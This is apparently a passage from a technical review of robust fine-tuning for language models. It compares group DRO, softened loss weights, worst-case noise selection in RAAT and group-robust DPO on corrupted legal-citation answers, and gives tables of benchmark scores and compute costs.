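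| Qwen3 8B | 62.04 | 67.60 | 67.75 |

Both methods gained between 5 and 7.4 points. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which may inflate all of them. The researchers describe the work as exploratory.

A smaller trial on the MATH benchmark is more relevant to the choice between hard and soft weights. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with ordinary training, 37.7% with group DRO over classes of problem, and 39.6% with the smoothed weights. The class-based weights had concentrated on about 12 groups, while the smoothed weights were spread over about 24, and in this trial the wider spread helped even the worst group.

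Late in training, much of the weight went to bins with a success rate between 0.6 and 0.9 rather than to problems the model always failed. The training algorithm may partly explain this. It scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem with eight wrong answers. RAAT's generation loss lacks this safeguard because it stays high on questions the model has no way to answer.

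On the 4B model, the stage that computes the weights took 0.355 seconds per step, compared with 0.043 in ordinary training. The experiments involve no retrieved passages, so they show only that group DRO can work in current language-model training.

### Group DRO with corrupted answers

*FinRegQA-EU*, the September 2026 study of EU financial regulation, uses data closer to RAAT's because it corrupts text in several named ways, but it corrupts the answers, while RAAT corrupts the passages. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on 359 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They damaged the rejected answer by citing the wrong law, citing the wrong article of the right law, adding a citation to a nonexistent law, or inserting an invented rule.

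Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Group robust preference optimization (GRPO) minimizes the same loss on the worst group. The study of difficulty groups uses an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm with the same abbreviation.

The four kinds of corruption would be natural groups, as would the two regulators whose questions make up the data. The paper doesn't state which groups the training runs used, so one can't treat its result as a test of group DRO over kinds of corruption. The table shows scores on 100 held-out questions. Three other language models graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the citation score measures how well the cited provisions match those in the official answer.

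| Training | Overall grade | Accuracy grade | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.959 | not compared here | 0.245 |
| DPO | 2.085 | 1.589 | 0.229 |
| Group-robust DPO | 2.056 | 1.607 | 0.229 |

The robust objective did not beat the ordinary one. Its overall grade was slightly lower, its citation score was the same, and its accuracy grade was higher by 0.018 on a five-point scale, which means little with 100 questions. Both had lower citation scores than the untuned model. The paper gives no score for the worst group, which is the only score the robust objective is designed to raise.

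Another experiment ran DPO on each kind of corruption alone. The overall grades ranged only from 1.989 for swapped articles to 2.027 for swapped laws, all below the 2.085 from training on the full mixture. Because the kinds differ so little, a method can gain little by picking the worst one.

### Comparing the options

No published work seems to test group DRO over types of retrieval noise. The closest work, such as *Task-level Distributionally Robust Optimization for Large Language Model-based Dense Retrieval* (2024) and *Enhancing Dense Retrievers' Robustness with Group-level Reweighting* (2023), trains the retriever instead of the model that answers from the retrieved passages. The experiments with softened weights described above don't involve retrieved passages.

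The table compares the methods on RAAT's four context versions. As before, a forward pass counts as one unit and a backward pass as two. A step of the first three methods covers all four versions of a question, while a step of group DRO or a curriculum covers one prompt.

| Method | What it needs | Cost per step | Which types receive gradient | Tested on retrieval noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noisy training | The four versions | 12 | All, equally | Yes |
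| Worst-case selection | The four versions and their current losses | 6 | Only the costliest for each question | Yes, but only with RAAT's added terms |
| Softened weights | The same, and a temperature | 12, or 6 with one version drawn at random | All, with more for higher losses | No, only on other language tasks |
| Online group DRO | A type label for each prompt, and a step size | 3 | One per step, and every type over time | No known test |
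| Easy-to-hard curriculum | Contexts sorted by difficulty in advance | 3 | Every type, in a fixed order | Yes, with five passages per prompt |

Softened weights would be the easiest addition to RAAT's experiment, because RAAT already computes the four losses and only the rule for combining them would change. A series of runs at different temperatures, with the same prompts and number of updates, would range from nearly selecting the largest loss to weighting all four almost equally. If the score with irrelevant noise fell steadily as the temperature dropped, that would be much stronger evidence of neglect than the single run without the spread penalty. If a temperature in the middle scored best, there would be no need to choose between the average and the maximum.
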